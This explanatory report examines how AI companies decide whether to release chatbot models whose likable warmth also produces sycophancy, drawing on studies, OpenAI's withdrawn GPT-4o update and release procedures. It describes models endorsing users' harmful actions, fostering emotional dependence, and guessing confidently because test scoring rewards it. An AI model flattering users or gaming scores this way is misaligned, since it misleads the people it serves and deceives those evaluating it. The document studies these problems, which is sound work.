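# Deciding whether to ship an AI model when the behaviour users like also causes harm

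## What does it mean for a flaw to be part of a product's appeal?

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the underlying model several times a year, and each time they decide whether the new version is fit to release. The decision is hardest when a behaviour that attracts users also harms some of them. The best-documented case is a chatbot's readiness to agree with and encourage users, which makes it pleasant to use but can also reinforce false beliefs and bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model for this reason in April 2025.

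Suppose the owner of a bakery that has lost money for two years tells a chatbot one evening that he plans to borrow against his house to open another. He adds that this is the only thing he has felt hopeful about in months. The chatbot could acknowledge his hope and the work behind it, then tell him that the loan is a bad idea, because a new shop with the same prices and costs would probably double his losses and he could lose his home. It could then offer to go through the existing shop's accounts. Alternatively, it could start with the same kind words, tell him that he knows his trade and that successful people back themselves, and urge him to apply for the loan. He may well feel happier that evening if the chatbot endorses his plan.

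### Warmth and sycophancy

Both replies are warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The idea comes from social psychology, where warmth is a core dimension of how people judge one another and concerns whether someone means to help or to harm. The definition doesn't require agreement, so the baker can see good intent in a reply that opposes his loan.

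Only the endorsement is sycophantic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) repeats the common definition of sycophancy as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users to excess. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would benefit them. Because the first definition requires excess, a reply in favour of the plan would have been ordinary agreement if the bakery had been profitable and the loan small.

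OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, draws a similar line. A model may empathise with the reasons for a user's view, but it should not change its position solely to agree, and the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The spec also rules out white lies.

Researchers still dispute what counts as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish substantive sycophancy, where the user's stated view shifts the model's own judgment, from social sycophancy, which is a matter of manner (heavy praise, validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing). They report broad agreement that substantive sycophancy is undesirable, while judgments of social sycophancy depend on the setting. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement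 can also occur separately. For example, a reply can admire the baker's courage but oppose the loan, or approve the loan without complimenting the baker.

Isley and colleagues illustrate their distinction with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. The model can express understanding of the poem's appeal and then either name its flaws or call it excellent. It can also bluntly call the poem bad, or say flatly that it likes the poem, which is sycophancy without warmth. Isley and colleagues call the combination of friendly engagement and unchanged judgment "receptive independence", and the frank reply to the baker is an example.

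### The entangled flaw

Even if a warm and frank reply is possible, the company may still face a dilemma, because training shapes a model's general tendencies, and strengthening one can strengthen another. Ibrahim and colleagues give a reason to expect this. People who come across as warm attend to others' feelings and sometimes avoid contradicting them, so friendly phrasing should often appear alongside a reluctance to contradict in the human writing that models learn from. Training that strengthens the phrasing may then strengthen the reluctance too.

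An entangled flaw is a harmful behaviour that comes from the same trait users value, so reducing one may reduce the other. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects". Anthropic sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its own models, and found that training a model to push back can produce replies that sometimes feel excessive to the user.

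The definition uses "may" because the link between trait and harm can be strong or weak, and might hold under one training method but not another. The baker's example shows that a single reply can be both kind and honest, but not that a company can get such replies reliably across millions of conversations it never sees.

Like sycophancy, a chatbot's patience can both attract users and harm them. A chatbot that is patient at any hour is good company, but it can also draw a person away from other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, a pattern usually called emotional reliance.

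Users don't value an ordinary defect, such as a wrong medication dose, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists among "execution errors". They may not notice the error, but nobody who learns of it wants to keep it, so users complain about the same errors that the company has an interest in fixing. But the baker whose plan for a new shop the model endorsed sees nothing to complain about. He may give the endorsement a thumbs-up, and if the shop fails a year later, neither he nor the company is likely to trace the failure to one evening's conversation.

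Misuse is also different in that the user intends the harm. If someone asks for help with a violent act, the company can close the account or train the model to refuse. Neither remedy suits the baker, because he has asked for nothing forbidden and the loss would fall on him and his family. A ban would also take away whatever good advice he gets along with the bad.

### How an update reaches users

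OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's procedure for such updates. Other developers' details will differ, but the order of steps is a fair guide to how changes to a chatbot's manner get from training to the public.

1. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, tune it on examples of ideal replies, and then score the replies it produces. These scores are the reward signals: they make some responses more likely and others less likely, and they can reflect correctness, safety or whether users like the answer.
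2. In offline evaluation, staff run the model on prepared questions and conversations before any user meets it. OpenAI now draws some of these from difficult conversations in real use, as OpenAI explains in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.
3. In expert spot checks, experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge how it behaves. OpenAI's informal name for these is "vibe checks".
4. In safety tests, staff look for dangerous output, such as help for a malicious user or a poor answer to a question about suicide. Some of these tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result is enough by itself to stop the release.
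5. In an A/B test, the company gives the old and new versions to small, randomly chosen groups of users. It then compares their ratings and how much they use the product.
6. In the rollout, the company extends the new version to everyone, either at once or to growing groups.
7. In monitoring, staff watch usage, feedback and reports for problems that the earlier steps missed.

The content of these steps changes faster than their order. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. The table of contents of the document OpenAI published with its August 2026 ChatGPT update lists separate tests for users under 18 and mental health tests with simulated users.

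### The company's choices

At any of these steps or afterwards, the company has more options than shipping or not shipping. These options affect existing users quite differently.

| Choice | What the company does | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Gives the new version to everyone | Their chatbot changes, usually without their asking. Those who enjoy the trait and those it harms receive it together. |
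| Hold back | Keeps the current version in place | They keep what they know, faults included, and miss anything else the update improved. |
| Retrain | Alters the training to weaken the flaw | Before release, they wait. After release, a manner they have grown used to changes. |
| Stage | Releases to growing groups, with a chance to stop between them | The early groups carry the risk for the rest, who stay on the old version in the meantime. |
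| Restrict | Limits the version, or some of its features, to certain users | Some keep it and others lose it or never get it. |
| Roll back | Replaces the new version with an earlier one | They return to a familiar model. Anyone who preferred the newer one loses it. |
| Retire | Removes a model from the product permanently | They lose it for good, including those who are attached to it or have built work around it. |

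A company can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. This is quicker than retraining but changes the model less deeply.

Restriction covers the widest range of measures. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, lists limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and recommends combining them to fit the incident. For example, a developer can limit access to a named group or reset a session after a set number of prompts. The paper is about catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, where the suspected source of danger is the user or the model's capabilities. With an entangled flaw, the people a company would most want to protect may be the ones who most want access, and the company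 first has to identify them.

According to the same paper, delay makes a model harder to withdraw because more people come to depend on it, and for more sensitive purposes, so customers and shareholders press harder against removal. A company that withdraws a model within days disappoints few people. The dependence the paper describes is mostly commercial: a business builds an application on the model, and the application breaks when the model is withdrawn. When people confide in a chatbot, withdrawing it can disrupt a routine or end something the user regards as a relationship, and a fallback system may not replace either.

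*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts responses to a risk more coarsely, into four types: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Retraining or restricting a model mitigates the risk, while holding the model back or retiring it avoids the risk. A company that releases a model with a known flaw is accepting the risk, whether or not anyone there has written that down.

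### What the choice turns on

The choice between these options depends on whether the appeal can be separated from the harm, how much harm remains after the company has done what it can to reduce it, and what drawbacks the alternatives have.

Separation comes first because achieving it would remove most of the dilemma. If retraining can keep the kind words and drop the endorsement, the company spends time and engineering effort, and users lose little that they would defend on reflection. Retraining may only partly succeed. A model might stick to medical facts but still endorse a personal plan like the baker's, which can't be checked against a reference book. A company can also easily misjudge whether retraining has worked. Isley and colleagues argue that acknowledgement, hedging and a search for common ground are marks of good listening, and that common tests for social sycophancy count much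 the same behaviours against a model. A company that trained against such a test could remove the kindness and believe that it had removed the flaw.

Residual risk is the harm still expected once all the chosen safeguards are in place. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses the standard wording, "risk remaining after risk treatment", and treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. When a model is widely used, even an unlikely harm can affect many people, and testers can easily miss it. In spring 2025 OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A harm that affected one in ten thousand of them would affect 50,000 people, yet a tester who held a thousand conversations with the model, each at those odds, would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A favourable average can also hide who is harmed, because it can combine a slight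 gain in pleasantness for nearly everyone with a ruinous decision for a few. NIST also warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low.

The drawbacks of the alternatives depend on what users would have instead. That could be last month's version, which may flatter nearly as much, a competitor's product, a frank friend, or nobody, but it is never a flawless chatbot. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to consider viable alternatives that don't involve AI. Companies also need to assess harm to users separately from harm to the business, since cancelled subscriptions reduce revenue but are weak evidence that the people who left are worse off. The available alternatives can change the decision even when the amount of harm is the same. A company could defend a residual risk while nobody knows how to lower it, but that risk becomes hard to defend once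 a month of retraining would reduce it.

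## Why do ratings, tests and business targets favour the flawed behaviour?

Retraining lowers the risk only if the company rewards the right replies, and its most plentiful evidence about replies is whether users liked them. This evidence comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two drafts, and whether users come back the next day. If the baker gives an endorsement a thumbs-up, training on that rating pushes the model towards giving more endorsements.

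### How a user rating can tip the training

Suppose developers score each candidate reply to the baker with an invented formula:

reward = P + w·U

P is the score from checks the company already had, such as correctness and safety. U is the rating users would give the reply, and w is the weight the developers put on that rating. The frank reply has a P of 0.8 and a U of 0.4. The flattering reply has a P of 0.6 and a U of 0.9.

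| Weight on user ratings (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Frank |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Flattering |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | Flattering |

When w is 0, the flattering reply scores 0.2 less than its rival. Each unit of w raises its score by 0.5 relative to the rival's, so it scores higher once w exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. Users' tastes are the same in every row, and the developers have changed only how much ratings count, without deciding to reward flattery. But training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.5 makes training favour the flattering reply instead of its rival.

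The tipping point also depends on how well the other checks can tell the two replies apart. If the baker had asked about a medicine, a fact-checker could have marked a false answer down heavily, and that answer would have needed a large w to win. But he asked about a loan, and there is no known right answer to check the replies against. If the checks gave both replies a P of 0.7, any weight above zero would make the flattering one win. Ratings therefore have the most influence over personal advice, where the company has the least other evidence of which reply is better.

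### Do people prefer the reply that misleads them?

The example assumes that users rate flattery above frankness. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after measuring how often chatbots side with the user. They ran 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, on three sets of prompts in which people describe something they have done or might do. They then calculated the share of replies that endorsed the action, excluding those that took no clear side.

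On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action about 48% more often than human respondents did. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, which included lying about having sent documents and forging a former supervisor's signature.

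Cheng and colleagues then fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The endorsing chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

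| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right", after endorsement compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

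Repair here means apologising, taking the first step to improve things or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

People still preferred the endorsing replies. They rated the quality of these replies 9 to 15% higher, reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. These gaps are smaller than the one in the invented example. If the frank reply had a U of 0.60 and the flattering reply 0.67, with P unchanged, the flattering reply would win only once w approached 3. A modest preference matters most where the other checks can barely detect the flaw, as with the baker's loan.

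The ratings may be high partly because readers don't recognise the flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that users in the study could not tell when a model was being too agreeable, and that the models rarely told people outright that they were right. One user had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Participants often described the endorsing models as objective or fair, and those who saw the adviser as more objective shifted their judgment further.

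The first experiment also tested the effect of friendliness separately from endorsement. Half the replies had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, which suggests that a friendly tone doesn't harm judgment by itself. A company that made its chatbot sound less friendly but let it keep endorsing bad decisions would therefore leave the harm in place. However, the experiment only measured how people responded to finished replies. Training a model to sound friendly may still change what it tells people, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

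The experiments have limits that matter for a launch decision. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of endorsement and disapproval, but not how much of it comes from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live-chat experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants who left more certain may have been right. The participants were all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions after a single session, not whether anyone later made peace.

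*Science*, which published the study, carried an exchange about it in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on user preference. But Meng questioned the use of human responses as a benchmark, because real people flatter one another too, and strangers on a forum may be harsher than anyone the user would normally ask. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could diminish "the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

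In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline fits a product that people use as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often expect neutrality from an AI, and a second baseline of paid online raters gave similar results. They left open whether friends would side with the user more often than strangers do. Meng's objection matters for judging how excessive the models' agreement is, but it has little bearing on the experiments. Those compared one reply with another, so no human baseline was needed to show that endorsement changed what people intended to do.

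### Does liking track benefit?

Several studies have followed users for weeks, and they give little support to the idea that people come to favour whatever does them good. A company could use that idea to defend ratings and return visits as rough but usable measures of benefit.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable with other people and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it.

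A product team would normally welcome both long sessions and high trust. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to the long sessions instead of resulting from them. The study also had no group without a chatbot. One of its randomised comparisons suggests that a feature that raises use does not necessarily harm users. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for people who typed, but they were slightly less lonely and less dependent once the analysis adjusted for time spent.

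*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that comes close to the missing comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to have AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and people saw others in person more. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The longer break had no measurable effect on working hours, mood or general well-being.

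Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about flattery. It does show that a product can have a good rate of return visits while slightly harming its users' social lives. The study may also have missed the people most attached to AI, because everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford came closer to studying the entangled flaw by varying a model's manner directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens one trait. They used it to control how far the model sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs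 of interest in the person. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, ranging from distant to intensely sociable. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had warmed to the versions that avoided a relationship. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. But attachment to them grew. Sadness at the end of conversations was about six points higher with these versions and increased over the month, and people who had used them expressed more desire for AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the researchers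 found no benefit to emotional or social health.

The averages hide that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers treat this as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person shows the pattern. The pattern is a statistical profile in a general population, not a clinical diagnosis.

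For a company comparing two versions of a model, the timing of users' ratings matters as much as which version they favour. A rating after one conversation measures a sociable model when its appeal is highest, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term preferences overstate long-term approval. Counting return visits could also mislead, because people may keep wanting a product even as they enjoy it less. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a company that increased the trait until users objected would pass through the most habit-forming level. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to that level.

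These experiments gave people models that the researchers had altered, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined ordinary use. In the study, a conversation counts as potentially disempowering if it could leave someone with false beliefs, or if someone hands the chatbot a moral judgment or a personal decision that should reflect their own values. An automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, potential distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

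The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received an above-average share of thumbs-up. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. The share was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude that it didn't sound like them.

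So a rating can reflect harm when the user discovers the harm before rating the conversation. The data are limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more independent-minded reply. Still, if users had noticed these patterns and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether such preferences carry over into training. A preference model learns to predict which replies people favour, and developers use its scores as a reward signal. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one many times, and selected the best answers using an Anthropic preference model trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Stronger selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were.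 In terms of the invented formula, Anthropic's other goals seem to have offset the user's preference without reversing it. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### A second case: confident guessing

Even without user ratings, a company that tests its model only on questions with known answers can still reward a flaw that comes with something users want. People like direct answers, and a model that gives them more readily will produce more correct answers but also more confident false ones, usually called hallucinations.

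*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces the persistence of hallucinations to how developers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that always guesses scores higher than a similar model that admits when it is unsure.

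Suppose two models take a 100-question test that gives one point for each correct answer, and each model knows 60 of the answers. Model A declines the other 40 questions and scores 60. Model B guesses at all 40, gets 10 right and scores 70, so it looks like the better model even though it gave 30 false answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, Model A would still score 60 but Model B would drop to 40. Under that rule, guessing improves a model's expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

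Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored. They doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would be enough, because a developer who tunes a model on dozens of ordinary tests would still be rewarding guesses on nearly all of them. The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, because one new test for it has to compete with every measure that improves when the model agrees with the user.

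Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a benchmarking firm, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for the number of facts it got right, a measure that ignores wrong guesses. A version of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%, so a strong model doesn't have to guess often.

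Developers have brought the rate down. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. But subtracting errors from the score doesn't guarantee that the most cautious model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the table with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers correct. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. It answered so many questions correctly that its wrong guesses did little damage to its score. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, since a person checking a drug dose may care more about the wrong answers than the correct ones.

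### What the business counts

Ratings and test scores influence a model through training and through the choice between candidate versions, while business targets influence what the people choosing hope to find. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI adopted such targets. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had the company start tracking how many people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025 the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

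The measure goes up whether people return because ChatGPT is useful or because they want reassurance, so it can't be used alone to tell why they came back. In defence of the measure, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that a returning user is a sign that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, and a chatbot that nobody reopened would probably be a poor one.

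User preference had meanwhile become part of the training itself. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, which gives OpenAI millions of comparisons a day. People involved in training GPT-4o have said that these choices, known internally as "local user preference optimization", did much to shape the model. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on the company's science and reasoning tests, but users loved them. Engineers kept relying on the comparisons in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, its teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

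The commercial pressure continued after that episode. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who saw it, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

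Staff could meet such a goal without making the model flatter people, through faster replies, better search or a new feature. But flattery can bring people back, and a team with less than three months to gain 5% has a reason to prefer a version that does well in a short A/B test. Such a test may also miss the harm. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, so its effects can disappear in platform-wide averages.

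OpenAI's later growth seems to be evidence against this argument. In September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 800 million for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and most of that growth came after it had moved to a less validating default. Cheng and colleagues had argued that market forces alone were unlikely to reduce sycophancy. If a franker chatbot can gain hundreds of millions of users, companies may not have to choose between honesty and popularity.

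The figure does rule out the strongest version of the worry, that users will leave in large numbers if a company reduces flattery. It can't show how many users OpenAI would have gained with a more flattering model, because the models also became far more capable over the same months and the company added features. OpenAI also changed GPT-5's manner, and by the end of November 2025 customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid", so some of the growth may have come from restoring what people had missed.

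When a team chooses between two versions of an update, it compares how many users of each came back. The difference is perhaps one or two per cent, and it can favour the more flattering version whether the company as a whole is growing or shrinking. Kirk and colleagues found that more than half of the sociable models' lead in engagement had gone after twenty conversations, which suggests that the difference might look smaller if the team waited. A company that ran its comparisons for months instead of days could find that frankness loses it fewer users than it feared, although it would have to delay its updates.

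## Can a chatbot be made warm without becoming less accurate?

If training can add warmth without reducing accuracy, a company can deal with the entangled flaw by spending some engineering time and launching later. If it can't, the company has to give up some warmth or some accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did no harm by itself, but they studied finished replies, not the training that produces them, so their finding doesn't settle the question.

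### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a chatbot warmer makes it less accurate in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. They drew 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. The sample was balanced across factual, creative, technical, advice and other requests, and it contained 3,667 chatbot replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validating phrases. The researchers told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and they compared a random 50 rewrites with the originals. The rewrites were therefore meant to teach a model a warmer style without teaching it anything false.

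The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning gives a finished model further training on a small set of examples. They tracked warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

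The researchers gave both versions questions with checkable answers, taking 500 each from tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and all 125 from a test about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They asked each question plainly, then with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. They also asked each of these wordings with and without a false belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

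The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test, and the warm models did worse on all four tests.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| Average for plain questions | 7.43 |
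| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

On average, the warm models gave about 74 more wrong answers per thousand than the originals. Relative to the original error rate on each test, errors rose by 60%. The gap widened most when users expressed sadness and did not change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness. It narrowed to 5.24 percentage points when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

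The tests in which users state a false belief come closest to measuring sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The warm models made 11 points more errors on these tests, but in the same analysis they also made 6.8 points more errors when the question contained no belief or emotion. So perhaps four of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with a mistaken user.

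The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the text doesn't explain how that range fits with an average of 7.43. The lower end matches the averages for users who are sad or mistaken. The upper end must come from particular models or tests, because none of the averages across the five models exceeds 12.1. The models differed widely. On the chart of each model's change in performance, the axis extends to a loss of 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. The average is the better guide for plain questions, and the range is more useful as a warning that some combinations of model and message do worse.

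### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks.

They gave both versions standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. In the other four, the new errors therefore probably did not come from a general loss of ability or a collapse of safety training. A company that relied on these common tests could have approved the warm versions without noticing the errors.

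The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But reply length explains only a small part of the gap, because warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for it.

In the most important check, the researchers trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The researchers accept that their cold and warm replies may have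 differed in more than warmth.

Finally, they used the system prompt to ask the same three models for warmth, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy often fell here too, but by less. When false beliefs were present, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A company that adjusts its chatbot's manner through instructions should therefore also test for lost accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. The main limitation is that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than a single round of fine-tuning on rewritten replies. The tests could also overstate the danger if real users rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But the training conversations were fairly ordinary, and a company building a companion app might use far more intimate ones. Many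 small developers of such apps rely on simple fine-tuning, so the results may apply more directly to them than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Was warmth the cause?

The *Nature* study did not include a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged, so the cold models don't rule out the possibility that fine-tuning itself caused some of the loss in accuracy. Fine-tuning on old ChatGPT conversations might reduce accuracy, and a blunt style might happen to offset that reduction. The cold models would then appear unharmed, and warmth would appear to have caused the whole loss in the warm models.

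Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source as Ibrahim and colleagues, nearly ten times as many as the earlier study used, and fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites, made with the earlier study's instructions. These are the average scores of the three models on the tests of facts and medicine that both studies used.

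| Test | Before fine-tuning | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On average, training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training material, which is long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. A model that adapts to one format gets worse at the other, whatever its tone.

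This objection is serious for small models but weaker for larger ones. Shi and colleagues trained only models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, a size at which Ibrahim and colleagues had also found general damage. The cold comparison used three larger models, and fine-tuning them on the same conversations did little harm. The studies also used different amounts of training, and ten times as many examples can change a model more.

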